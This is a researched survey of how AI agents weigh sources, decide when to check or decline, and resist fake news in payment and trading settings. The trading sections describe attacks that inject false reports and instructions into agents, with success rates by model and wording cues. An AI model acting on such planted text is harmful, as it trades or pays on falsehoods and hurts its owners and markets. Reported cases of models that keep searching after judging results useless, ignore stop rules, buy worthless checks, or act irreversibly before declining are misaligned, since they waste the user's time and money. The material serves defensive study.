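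A program that only counts the sources left after detected copies are removed is still easy to fool. If it accepts a claim once two seemingly separate sources report it, an attacker can publish ten lightly edited copies and needs only one to escape detection. If 92 percent of copies are caught and each escapes independently, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent. When Metales and colleagues generated groups of ten rewrites, the misses were concentrated in a few groups, so fewer groups got through than independent misses would imply.

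Removing copies also helps when a language model makes the final judgement, because repetition alone can sway a model. Metales and colleagues inserted invented claims into real articles and asked the model phi4 whether each claim was true. It accepted 67 percent of false claims when it saw all the rewritten reports and 14 percent when it saw one report from each group of copies. Removing copies also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

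Telling the model that reports are copies was less reliable than merging them beforehand. When a single report made false claims about invented people, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 percent of them. When three identical reports came with a note that they were one wire story, it accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected all the true ones. It should have trusted the three reports about as much as a single report.

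A model with enough time to examine its sources can trace where their evidence originated. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for grouping sources by "evidence root", such as a shared press release, interview or dataset. Articles from different outlets count as independent only if they have different roots. This method cannot expose two people who agree on a lie and write separate accounts of it. In the test with real articles, the rule requiring two separate sources accepted 99 percent of such claims.

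### Ranking documents by source

An agent that searches a large collection must first decide which documents to read. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds documents related to a question and puts the top few into the model's input. Most such programs rank documents only by how closely their meaning matches the question.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied that similarity by a weight for the type of source:

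| Source type | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

A government page with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.54, so it ranks above an AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.90, which scores 0.27. The rule requires only the table and a label for each document. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set the table's values by hand for health information.

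They tested it with ten questions and 120 documents, including ten they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48 to 72 percent, but the share of misleading ones fell only from 32 to 28 percent. Over ten questions, that is 12 more relevant documents and 2 fewer misleading ones, so most of the improvement came from replacing other, off-topic documents. Relevance depended only on topic, so the higher-weighted sources in this collection were probably also more often on topic, which may not be true elsewhere.

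A sensitivity test on four of the questions compared different gaps between the highest and lowest weights. Without weights, 50 percent of the top five were relevant. A gap of 0.25 raised this to 55 percent, and gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 80 percent. The exact weights may not matter much once they are far enough apart, but four questions are too few to be confident of this.

The labels matter more, because misleading documents with falsely high-ranking labels were harder to demote. The program therefore has to assign labels itself rather than accept a page's own label. The rule also doesn't account for copying, so five government pages that repeat the same mistake can fill all five places.

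### Spreading trust between related documents

A program can also score each document. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) link documents that support each other, contradict each other or come from the same source. People mark some documents as reliable or unreliable, and these marks influence the scores of related documents.

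Each document i gets a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1. The program chooses the scores that minimise the total of three penalties:

- w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² for two documents that support each other or share a source
- w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for two documents that contradict each other
- (τᵢ − y)² for a document that somebody has marked, where y is near 1 for reliable and near 0 for unreliable

The weight w is the program's confidence in the link. Suppose someone confirms the registry's entry for account A. Its score moves close to 1, and the directories' scores move close to 0 because they contradict it. A fourth directory that supports them would also get a low score, even though nobody had checked it.

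Without a mark, these penalties cannot determine which side is right, because the links fit equally well whether the program trusts the registry and distrusts the directories or does the opposite. Li and Chen's program gives each document a starting score based on how many others support or contradict it. In the payment example, the directories would start with high scores and the registry with a low one, and without feedback that order would not change. Three copies would then outscore the registry by supporting one another, so the program should merge copies before it builds the graph.

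Li and Chen's method ranks documents by giving 60 percent of the weight to trust and 40 percent to relevance. They tested it on three sets of 300 questions and planted documents supporting a wrong answer for half of the questions. When 30 percent of the documents were marked, 77 to 96 percent of the top five documents were factual, compared with 38 to 57 percent for ordinary retrieval. The share of correct answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.

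A further comparison on two of the datasets shows how much each part contributed:

| Method | Correct answers | Factual documents in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 31% | 51% |
| Marks without spreading | 36% | 62% |
| Spreading through support and contradiction only | 44% | 79% |
| Full method | 49% | 92% |

The third row is probably the fairest guide. These two datasets do not record where documents came from, so Li and Chen invented the source groups and never put factual and planted documents in the same group. A mark on one document therefore revealed the status of its whole group, whereas a real website may be right on one page and wrong on another. Li and Chen also simulated the marks, though the method still helped when 40 percent of them were wrong.

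Building the graph took 578 to 1,077 seconds for about 800 to 1,000 documents, while calculating the scores took less than half a second. The payment agent has 900 seconds, so its developer would have to build any graph of that size in advance. A report that appears at 3:45 would have no links in the graph until the program compared it with the other documents.

### Early reports from unknown sources

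Fixed weights tend to favour established institutions. Suppose the first account of a fire is an eyewitness's post on an unknown website. Its similarity of 0.90 multiplied by its weight of 0.35 gives a score of 0.315. A newspaper's old article about fire safety has a similarity of only 0.45, but its weight of 0.75 gives it a score of 0.338. If several such articles fill the top five places, the eyewitness's account never reaches the model.

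The disadvantage can also become permanent. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon updated their weights after each question, but source types that never reached the top five got no updates, and unknown sources stayed at 0.35. Requiring two sources is no fairer to the first source to report a claim. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, that rule accepted half of the true claims when half had only one source, and only 22 percent when 80 percent had only one.

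Low starting weights are defensible because high ones would encourage whitewashing, in which a source escapes a bad record by starting again under a new name. A low weight also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent rejects a claim. In a log-odds vote, a source with no record has a reliability of 0.50 and a weight of 0, so its report doesn't change the probability. Take-the-best would even follow an unknown source if no better one had covered the question.

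This defence works only if the program distinguishes sources that haven't reported on a claim from sources that contradict it. A lack of newspaper reports means little in the first minutes of a fire, but much more after several hours if newspapers would normally cover such a fire.

The objection is therefore stronger against using source weights to choose what the model reads than against using them to weigh conflicting claims. A developer could reserve one of the five places for the most relevant document from an unknown source, then record whether the document was right so that the source's score can change. An attacker's document could also take that place, so if no other document supports its claim, the agent should check the claim before sending money.

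## Choosing to act, check or decline

Suppose the company's overnight comparison shows that the three directories copied one another. Account A is then right with a probability of about 0.79, so if the payment agent pays A now, it has roughly a 20 percent chance of sending the money to the wrong account. A company might accept that risk for a $30 invoice but not for a $30,000 one. Whether the agent should pay, message the supplier first or hold the payment depends on what each mistake would cost.

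### What a check is worth

The value of information is the improvement an agent can expect from learning something before it decides. A check is worthwhile if this improvement outweighs the time and resources the check takes. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the result, the check has no value, however uncertain the agent was beforehand. For example, a company might waste time by asking a supplier about a doubtful $5 invoice. If holding the payment would cost more than $5, the company would pay whatever the supplier said.

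The benefit of a check comes entirely from the payments the agent would hold after a doubtful reply. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a check is scored by how much it lowers the risk of the planned action, the score can never be positive. A confirming reply lowers the chance that account A is wrong and a doubtful reply raises it, but weighted by how likely each reply is, the two average out to the original 20 percent. An agent that will pay A regardless therefore gains nothing by asking.

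### How the stakes change the decision

Wang and colleagues studied agents that act on stored memories. In their example, an agent saved a shipping address sixty days ago. It can send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be out of date in both cases. The algebra requires only a probability that a premise is false, so it works just as well for claims that don't come from memory, such as an account number from a registry.

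Five numbers determine the decision:

- p is the probability that the premise is false. Here that is the chance that account A is wrong, whereas p in the first description of the payment example was the chance that A is right.
- θ is the cost of acting on a false premise, such as money the company cannot recover.
- κ is the cost of declining, such as a late fee.
- c is the cost of the check.
- r is the check's reliability, the chance that it gives the right answer whether the premise is true or false.

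Let p = 0.2, κ = 10, c = 1 and r = 0.9. Paying A without checking has an expected cost of pθ, or 0.2θ, and declining costs 10. To find the cost of checking first, the agent needs the probability that the check will confirm account A:

π = (1 − p)r + p(1 − r) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

It also needs the chance that A is wrong after each result:

after a confirmation: p(1 − r) / π = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027

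after a refutation: pr / (1 − π) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

If the agent pays after a confirmation and declines after a refutation, its expected cost is

c + p(1 − r)θ + (1 − π)κ = 1 + 0.02θ + 2.6 = 3.6 + 0.02θ

Checking costs less than paying at once (0.2θ) when θ, the cost of a wrong payment, is above 20, and less than declining when θ is below 320. The agent should therefore pay at once if θ is below 20, check if it is between 20 and 320, and decline if it is higher. Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the same limits hold whether the unit is a dollar or a thousand dollars.

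The check is not worth doing when the most money is at stake. Even a confirmed account has a 2.7 percent chance of being wrong. Once θ exceeds about 370, the expected loss from that risk is greater than the cost of declining, so no result from the check could justify paying. When θ is between 320 and 370, the check could still change the decision, but its benefit is smaller than its cost.

The upper limit exists because the agent has only one imperfect check. Wang and colleagues show that a perfect check remains worthwhile however large the possible loss becomes, as long as it costs less than (1 − p)κ, which is 8 here. With imperfect checks, the limit rises to a loss of about 2,380 if the agent can make a second independent check, of the same cost and reliability, after the first confirms A. An agent handling a very large payment should therefore look for better evidence before it declines.

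The calculation also leaves out the fact that evidence against account A is evidence for account B. If the agent may pay B after a refutation, checking is worthwhile for losses between 10 and 320, rather than between 20 and 320. Wang and colleagues would treat a payment to B as a new proposal, which the agent must assess separately.

### When waiting raises the cost

The three ranges in Wang and colleagues' result assume a fixed checking cost. The following extension to delay is not in their paper. Suppose that waiting for the supplier's reply holds up the agent's other payments, which adds 5 to the cost of the check and raises c to 6. Checking first then has an expected cost of

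6 + 0.02θ + 2.6 = 8.6 + 0.02θ

It beats paying at once when 0.18θ is more than 8.6, so when θ is above about 48. It beats declining when 0.02θ is less than 1.4, so when θ is below 70. The table compares the options for five possible losses, assuming the agent makes the best use of the result:

| Loss from a wrong payment | Pay now | Check first (c = 1) | Check first (c = 6) | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
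| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 60 | 12.0 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 400 | 80.0 | 11.0 | 16.0 | 10 |

If checking costs c, the agent should check when the possible loss is between (c + 2.6)/0.18 and (7.4 − c)/0.02. The two limits meet at 50 when c is 6.4. If checking costs more than that, the agent should never check, and should pay if the possible loss is below 50 and decline if it is above 50.

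Each extra unit of cost lowers the upper limit by 50 but raises the lower limit by less than 6. In this example, the agent should therefore decline most of the range of payments that are no longer worth checking under time pressure, and make only a small part of that range unchecked. An agent that always paid without checking when short of time would make larger payments that it should decline.

The supplier may also fail to reply in time. If that happens half the time, and a missing reply is not evidence about the account, the check's expected benefit halves, to at most 3.2. If no reply has come by 3:55, the agent must again choose between paying and declining. By default, it should pay if the possible loss is below 50 and otherwise hold the payment.

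The agent can often avoid losing time by making other payments while it waits. The developer can also write some checks as ordinary code. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that a check in code takes microseconds, whereas a language model acting as judge takes seconds and uses tokens. Code can compare two dates to check whether a company sent a disclosure within three days, but it cannot judge whether a conflict of interest is serious. A program that only looks for a mention of a conflict would approve every disclosure that mentions one. The payment agent could use code to compare account numbers, but probably not to judge a supplier's explanation for changing banks.

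### A program that decides when to check

Wang and colleagues built a program called AMV-Guard that sits between an agent's plan and the tools that carry it out. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, the program works in four steps:

1. It lists the action's premises, using a language model and fixed rules about what each tool requires.
2. It estimates the probability that each premise is false, from features such as the age and source of the stored claim.
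3. It runs the check with the highest value after subtracting its cost, updates the probabilities, and repeats until no check is worthwhile.
4. It approves or declines the action. If a premise is almost certainly false, it sends the agent back to make a new plan.

AMV-Guard approves an action only if the chance of a serious loss is at most 5 percent, a limit the three-range calculation lacks. It also looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. If an action depends on two doubtful premises, confirming only one may leave too much risk, even though confirming both would make the action safe. In a development test, looking ahead raised the share of safe actions the program approved from 17 to 100 percent.

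The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change phone settings. The agents stored facts, and Wang and colleagues then changed some of the facts or made some of the checks unreliable. They compared AMV-Guard with a fixed policy that had the same information but chose its checks in advance:

| Policy | Cases with a harmful action approved | Average checking cost | Cases where an action went ahead | Tasks completed |
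|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% |
| Always check | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% |
| Fixed policy | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% |

AMV-Guard reduced the checking cost by 33.9 percent compared with the fixed policy and approved every safe action. It declined in 24 percent of cases, and in another 31.83 percent the agent finished without acting after learning that a premise was false. Two thirds of the actions the agents first proposed were harmful, probably a far higher share than for a company's payment agent, so the savings in ordinary work could be quite different.

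The zero-harm figure covers 600 test cases, each run three times with different check results. It excludes 40 cases in which the agent had initially chosen the wrong action. Across all 640 cases, 7.03 percent of runs included a harmful action, slightly more than the 6.82 percent under the fixed policy. With a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figure was 15.78 percent. The simulator does not score harms such as damage to a company's reputation.

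AMV-Guard did worse in a separate test, where it approved harmful actions in 8.23 percent of cases with unfamiliar kinds of tools and 15.19 percent of cases with unfamiliar kinds of data. It sometimes failed to list a premise in these tests, and it cannot check a premise it has not listed. For example, a payment agent might check the account number but not whether the company has already paid the invoice.

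Wang and colleagues also tested the decision rule in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, leaving out the steps that identify premises and choose among several checks. The rule's checking cost was 21.3 percent lower than the fixed policy's, and it allowed the action in 57.37 percent of cases. It approved harmful actions in 7.89 percent of cases, compared with 18.95 percent for an agent that always acted. But agents using the rule completed 28 percent of tasks, while those that always acted completed 35.5 percent. The test had only 100 tasks, so the small differences between the rule and the fixed policy are uncertain.

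### Whether models check sensibly on their own

A separate program would be unnecessary if models already judged well when a check is worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 invented situations involving partners who might make mistakes. The prompts stated the relevant probabilities and costs, so a program could calculate the best choice at each of three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9 percent of the situations. The other models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 percent.

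In 32 of the situations, no available test was worth its price. The models other than Sol still bought 108 tests, 61 of which could not have improved any later decision. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of the 32 situations. In one case, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Models also sometimes skipped worthwhile tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 situations where testing was worthwhile.

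Models can also overlook useful information when it isn't labeled as a check. In 15 other situations, the best first move cost slightly more upfront but showed how reliable a partner was. Sonnet 5 chose it only once. In matching versions of seven of these situations, Sonnet 5 could buy similar information as an explicit audit, and it did so every time. A payment agent might similarly overlook the option of sending a small first payment and asking the supplier to confirm receipt.

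An agent also has to decide when to stop looking. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required two facts and a search tool that sometimes returned paragraphs about unrelated topics. The agents could take up to eight actions, including the final answer. After each search, the researchers asked the model in a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so that the question would not affect what the agent did next.

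When the search tool had failed completely, all seven agents judged its results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, yet most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the program forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

Changing the prompt did not reliably fix this. When told how many actions they had left, the smaller models mostly answered on the last one. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to 16 actions, these models roughly doubled their searches with the broken tool without getting more answers right. Of four open models told to answer after five useless results, two ignored the rule and two followed it only partly. Switching on written reasoning made Qwen3-32B stop much earlier, but often too early.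 When the tool recovered after two failures, on 47 percent of questions the model answered before seeing any real result.

A rule in the surrounding program worked better. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the program removed every option except answering. This raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku 4.5. The limit of five suited a test in which broken tools recovered after at most three failures, so a developer would need to work out the right limit for real sources. For a payment agent, the last remaining option should be to decline rather than answer, because a bank account number recalled from training is not a safe substitute for one the search failed to find.

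Agents can search for too long and still take irreversible actions too soon. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents on legitimate tasks that become impossible, unjustified or harmful before or during the work. Wang and colleagues report that agents sometimes took an irreversible action before recognising that they should have declined.

### Learning when another search helps

Instead of a fixed limit, a program can use the results of earlier searches to decide whether to continue. Dong, Li and colleagues (2027), in *Stop or Clarify?*, tested this in a fact-checking system called SEAC. After a first search and verdict, SEAC calculates

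score = u + g − C

Here, u is the estimated risk of accepting the current verdict, g is the average benefit of further searches in similar earlier cases, and C is the penalty for another search, set at 0.10. SEAC searches again if the score is above 0.56 and searches remain. It uses observable changes, such as higher confidence and more consistent evidence, to estimate the benefit, so it does not need to know the right answer.

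Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this score is only loosely related to the value of information. Suppose u is 0.9 and similar searches have made matters slightly worse, so that g is −0.1. The score is still 0.7, so SEAC searches again. A high risk of error can therefore trigger a search that past experience suggests will not help.

SEAC was right on 71.3 percent of scientific claims, 65.4 percent of political claims and 64 percent of claims about Wikipedia topics. The best competing methods scored 66.7, 63.3 and 60.9 percent. The difference on the 300 scientific claims could be due to chance. SEAC averaged exactly one extra search per claim on the scientific and political sets, so it showed little ability there to choose when to search. It averaged 0.64 on the Wikipedia set.

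The benefit of the extra search is also unclear. Accuracy on the scientific claims rose from 36.3 to 71.3 percent when SEAC could search again. But Dong and colleagues' count of individual verdicts shows a smaller gain, from 163 correct (54 percent) to 197 (66 percent). In that count, the extra search corrected 52 verdicts and made 18 correct ones wrong.

### When the inputs are guesses

All these calculations need numbers that nobody knows exactly. The model's own confidence may be the worst source for p. When Wang and colleagues used uncorrected confidence in AMV-Guard, it made no checks and approved harmful actions in 65.83 percent of cases. After they fitted the probabilities to past cases, it approved no harmful actions in the same test. With only a tenth of the fitting data, it approved harmful actions in 3.4 percent of cases and blocked 14 percent of the safe ones.

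The payment example shows how much the limits can move when p or r changes:

| Chance that the account is wrong | Reliability of the check | Pay if the loss is below | Decline if the loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 31 | 720 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 20 | 320 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 14 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 26 | 145 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 17 | 670 |

If the directories turn out to be independent, the risk of paying account B is about 0.4. The upper limit of the checking range changes most, so the largest payments need the best estimates. A check can also be far less reliable than its past record suggests if a fraudster controls the source it relies on. But a payment with a possible loss of 100 falls in the checking range in every row. A developer can run the calculation with several plausible values and look for better estimates only when the resulting decisions differ.

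The costs of mistakes may be harder to estimate. If a late payment would cost 100 because the supplier would stop deliveries, the agent should pay without checking when the possible loss is up to 150, and decline only when it is above 3,650. In another test, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the losses while keeping the actions and evidence the same. AMV-Guard approved harmful actions in none of the high-loss cases but in 64.2 percent of the medium-loss cases. A company that entered a high loss as a medium one could therefore lose most of the protection without any visible fault in the program.

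A model given exact probabilities can still choose badly if it has to compare the costs itself. When Chu and Huang gave GPT-6 Luna the exact probabilities in 24 situations, it corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones. The payment agent's developer can avoid this by having ordinary code compare the three expected costs.

Someone must also decide whose losses count. The company pays the late fee, but a late payment may leave the supplier unable to pay its staff. If κ includes only the company's fee, the agent will hold more payments than the supplier would consider right. Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing losses that people set by hand, because a wrong value changes the agent's decisions without producing an error message.

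## Fake news and trading agents

Trading agents usually have less time to check information than payment agents do, and they read news that anyone could have written. Researchers have therefore used trading to measure how agents act on text they have not verified.

### Agents in ordinary brokerage accounts

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. In late September it gave all its roughly 29 million customers access to built-in agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). A customer can tell an agent in plain English to buy $200 of a stock, or to check the market every morning and trade under certain conditions. Customers of eToro, Public and Coinbase can also connect agents.

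Far fewer people use these agents than have access to them. By late September, over 150,000 Robinhood customers, about 0.5 percent, had opened accounts for agents. Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes the same figure as tool queries. TradingPedia's description is more plausible, because the figure works out to about 200 per account per day and tool queries would include price lookups.

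An agent can spend only the money a customer has moved into its separate account, according to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*. Customers can also limit the size of its trades or require their approval for each one, but both settings are optional. Roberts adds that it is unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong.

Public officials have focused mainly on the risk of many agents doing the same thing at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the SEC, the US markets regulator, 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding. The Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

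Regulators already require safeguards for older trading programs. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to have a way to cancel all their unexecuted orders. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model.

### False reports and false instructions

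In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested how easily false text changes an agent's trades. Their main agent made each decision with a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They recorded its decisions on 15 US stocks using ordinary market data and news, then added one piece of false text. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. When they repeated the original inputs 150 times, no decision changed, so random variation is unlikely to explain the results.

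The full study covered about 10,000 decisions. False market information changed 62 percent of decisions on average, and false instructions changed 14 percent:

| False text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that reach the same conclusion | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague shift in sentiment | 50.7% |
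| Instructions to the agent (average of four kinds) | 13.8% |

One kind of instruction tried to misuse the agent's tools, but this agent had no tools. Excluding that kind raises the last figure only to 16.2 percent. False reports had an advantage because the agent was supposed to act on news. Two short reports of executive scandals changed its decision on every stock in every run.

An attacker who uses false reports to steer an agent's trades does not always make it lose money, because the result also depends on how prices move. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks with accounts that started with $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single false report left the accounts $30 or $125 better off on average, depending on whether it encouraged buying or selling. Daily false reports that encouraged buying left them $1,309 better off, because most of the stocks rose,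 while daily reports that encouraged selling cost them $309.

### Credibility cues and the agent's plans

Wang and Saxena found that small changes in wording could make an attack fail completely. Removing either the source or the signs of urgency from one false report cut its success rate from 100 to 0 percent, although the claimed event was the same. Describing reports as unconfirmed reduced their success by 60 to 80 percent. They tested each report on only one stock, with five runs per wording, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

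Giving an unsourced claim less weight is reasonable, but an attacker can easily invent a source. The agent did take into account which company a report named. When Wang and Saxena gave it a false report about a different company, it changed its decision only 7 percent of the time.

The effect of false information also depended on what the agent was about to do. A false panel of indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12 percent when it was about to buy. The panel could give the agent a reason to trade when it had none, but rarely overrode real indicators that favoured buying. False reports of specific events changed 69 and 100 percent of decisions in the same two situations. Each stock appeared in only one of the two situations, so differences between the stocks may explain part of the gap.

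When the agent already owned a stock, none of the attacks changed its decision because it was already planning to sell. This result is therefore not evidence that it can resist them.

The strongest false reports still worked every time, even when Wang and Saxena added as many as 240 other headlines. But those headlines were about the wider market and did not contradict the false report. A test with genuine, conflicting reports about the same company would be more informative, and Wang and Saxena leave that to future work.

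### Results for newer models

GPT-4o-mini is old and small, so its 62 percent is a poor estimate for a current agent. Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on other models, using five stocks. On average, the attacks succeeded 65 percent of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44 percent against the larger GPT-4o and 45 percent against GPT-5, a reasoning model. GPT-4o resisted the false indicators and the false agreement between sources every time, but changed 93 percent of its decisions after reports of specific events. GPT-5 changed 43 percent of its decisions after those reports and 60 percent after the false indicators.

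The tests so far had placed the false text under a label marking it as adversarial, which a real attacker would leave out. In another test, Wang and Saxena removed the label and placed the text first among the ordinary headlines:

| Model | Changed with label | Changed without label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

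A developer who saw only the labelled test might have concluded that Claude was immune. The 12 reports in this comparison were those that had worked best on the main agent, so typical reports would probably be less effective. None of these models is among the most capable available in October 2026.

### Four hoaxes replayed

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested three models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and received recent prices, its profit or loss, and sometimes a headline. When an unsourced headline said the SEC was investigating the company, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

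Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The others were the AP tweet of 2013, a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly, and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Wang and Saxena replaced Emulex's name with that of the stock in the test, and changed "Barack Obama" in the AP tweet to "the President".

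| Hoax | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | Sold every time |
| AP tweet, name changed | 99% | 96% | Almost always held |
| Pentagon report | 99% | 90% | Almost always held |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 25% | 97% | Never sold |

Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP and Pentagon hoaxes, and in 307 of those it wrote that the report needed confirmation. That is the right response to an alarming, unsupported report. But Luna accepted the Emulex press release without question, perhaps because a company's own announcement looks like confirmation. Wang and Saxena did not test true reports of similar events, so Luna might have held during a real attack on the White House too.

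Gemini sold in 96 percent of cases when the AP tweet did not name Barack Obama, but in only 28 percent when the tweet included his name. With the name included, Gemini did not sell in 116 cases, and in 98 of those it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. A 2026 report that places Obama in the White House is suspicious anyway, but many of these answers clearly came from memory. Gemini had recognised a famous hoax without identifying what was wrong with the claim. A developer who tests an agent only on well-known hoaxes could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will handle a new one.

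### Whether the text can give a fake away

Wang and Saxena claim that content alone cannot separate a false report from a true one. This is correct when the two texts are identical, because a filter must then block both or neither. But real hoaxes are often written less carefully, as the style mistakes in the AP tweet showed. A filter could catch such mistakes or give less weight to very unlikely events. This would stop careless attackers, but others would correct the style and choose a more plausible event.

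In Wang and Saxena's experiment, removing credibility cues made an attack fail. This shows that the agent relied on cues that real reports also carry, but other differences between real and false reports might still help a filter tell them apart. Wang and Saxena did not train a filter on matched true and false reports, which would have tested this.

An agent that checks a news report against the market's reaction can also be misled. If other agents have already sold because of the same false report, the falling price will seem to confirm it without adding independent evidence.

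Checking the source's identity is not enough either. The four hoaxes arrived through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service, so Wang and Saxena think all of them would probably have passed a check of the source label. An agent needs to confirm the claim itself, for example by looking for an official filing or asking a second outlet how it knows.

### Debate, review and fixed routines

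Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared the single agent with three such arrangements on eight stocks, using one attack of each of the five kinds. In the first, a news analyst reported to a risk reviewer, who reported to a trader. In the second, three analysts with different specialities reported to an aggregator, which combined their views for the trader. In the third, three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader acted.

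The attacks changed 75 percent of the single agent's decisions, 28 percent with the risk reviewer, 9 percent with the aggregator and 74 percent with the debate. The false report appeared in the analysts' work in every run of all three arrangements. The aggregator presented it as one doubtful point among several, and the trader usually didn't act on it. In the debate, the analysts persuaded one another to agree, and the trader treated their agreement as support, although all of it came from one false report.

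The aggregator is promising, but it may also ignore real emergencies. It reduced the attacks' success without using any evidence from outside the feed, so if a true report arrived in the same words alongside the same market data, the aggregator would presumably reduce that report's influence too. Wang and Saxena found that when there was no attack, the aggregator made the same decisions as the single agent on all eight stocks. However, the single agent chose to trade only one of the eight, and the study did not test true breaking news.

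A more rigid routine may also limit the damage. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared an adaptive agent, which chose its own tools and next steps, with a procedural agent, which always followed the same stages of analysis, decision and execution. Both started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks over one month of past prices.

The adaptive agent earned 7.81 percent without news, 11.59 percent with genuine news, and 5.26 percent with false reports in its feed. With the false reports, it put an average of 41 percent of its portfolio into its largest holding. The procedural agent earned 5.83 percent with false reports and put an average of 13 percent into its largest holding. Its biggest fall from a peak was 0.99 percent, compared with 4.92 percent for the adaptive agent.

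These results suggest that the procedural agent's habits limited its losses, but not that it recognised false news. It had invested only 27 percent of its money on average, so any mistake would have cost it less. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to its structure and say that the false reports still influenced its decisions. They list no results for the procedural agent without false reports, so it is unclear how much those reports affected it. The test also left out trading fees and covered only one month.

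### Four hundred agents and one headline

An agent that sells 300 shares by mistake hurts mainly its owner. To find out what happens when many agents make the same mistake, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100. Every second, the price changed by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ is the effect of one share on the price. It started at $0.0004 and rose up to fivefold when the price became volatile. Other simulated investors, called value traders, bought 80 shares per second for every dollar the price was below $100.

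Each agent held 300 shares and acted according to the choices Wang and Saxena had measured for one of the three models. It made a decision every four minutes, which is how long TradingAgents, a popular open-source system, took in their tests. Ten minutes into each run, the false SEC headline reached about 14 in 15 agents.

A rough calculation shows why this can crash the market. Together, 400 agents hold 120,000 shares. A large investor who sells that many over ten minutes sells 200 per second. The value traders buy 80 shares per second for each dollar the price is too low, so they match those sales when the price is $2.50 too low. In the simulation, the investor's sales lowered the price by 2.6 percent. The agents sell within four minutes, or about 470 shares per second, which the value traders match only when the price is about $5.80 too low. The agents also sell in blocks of 300, which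 push the price down further before the value traders catch up. Their sales lowered the price by about 9.6 percent on average.

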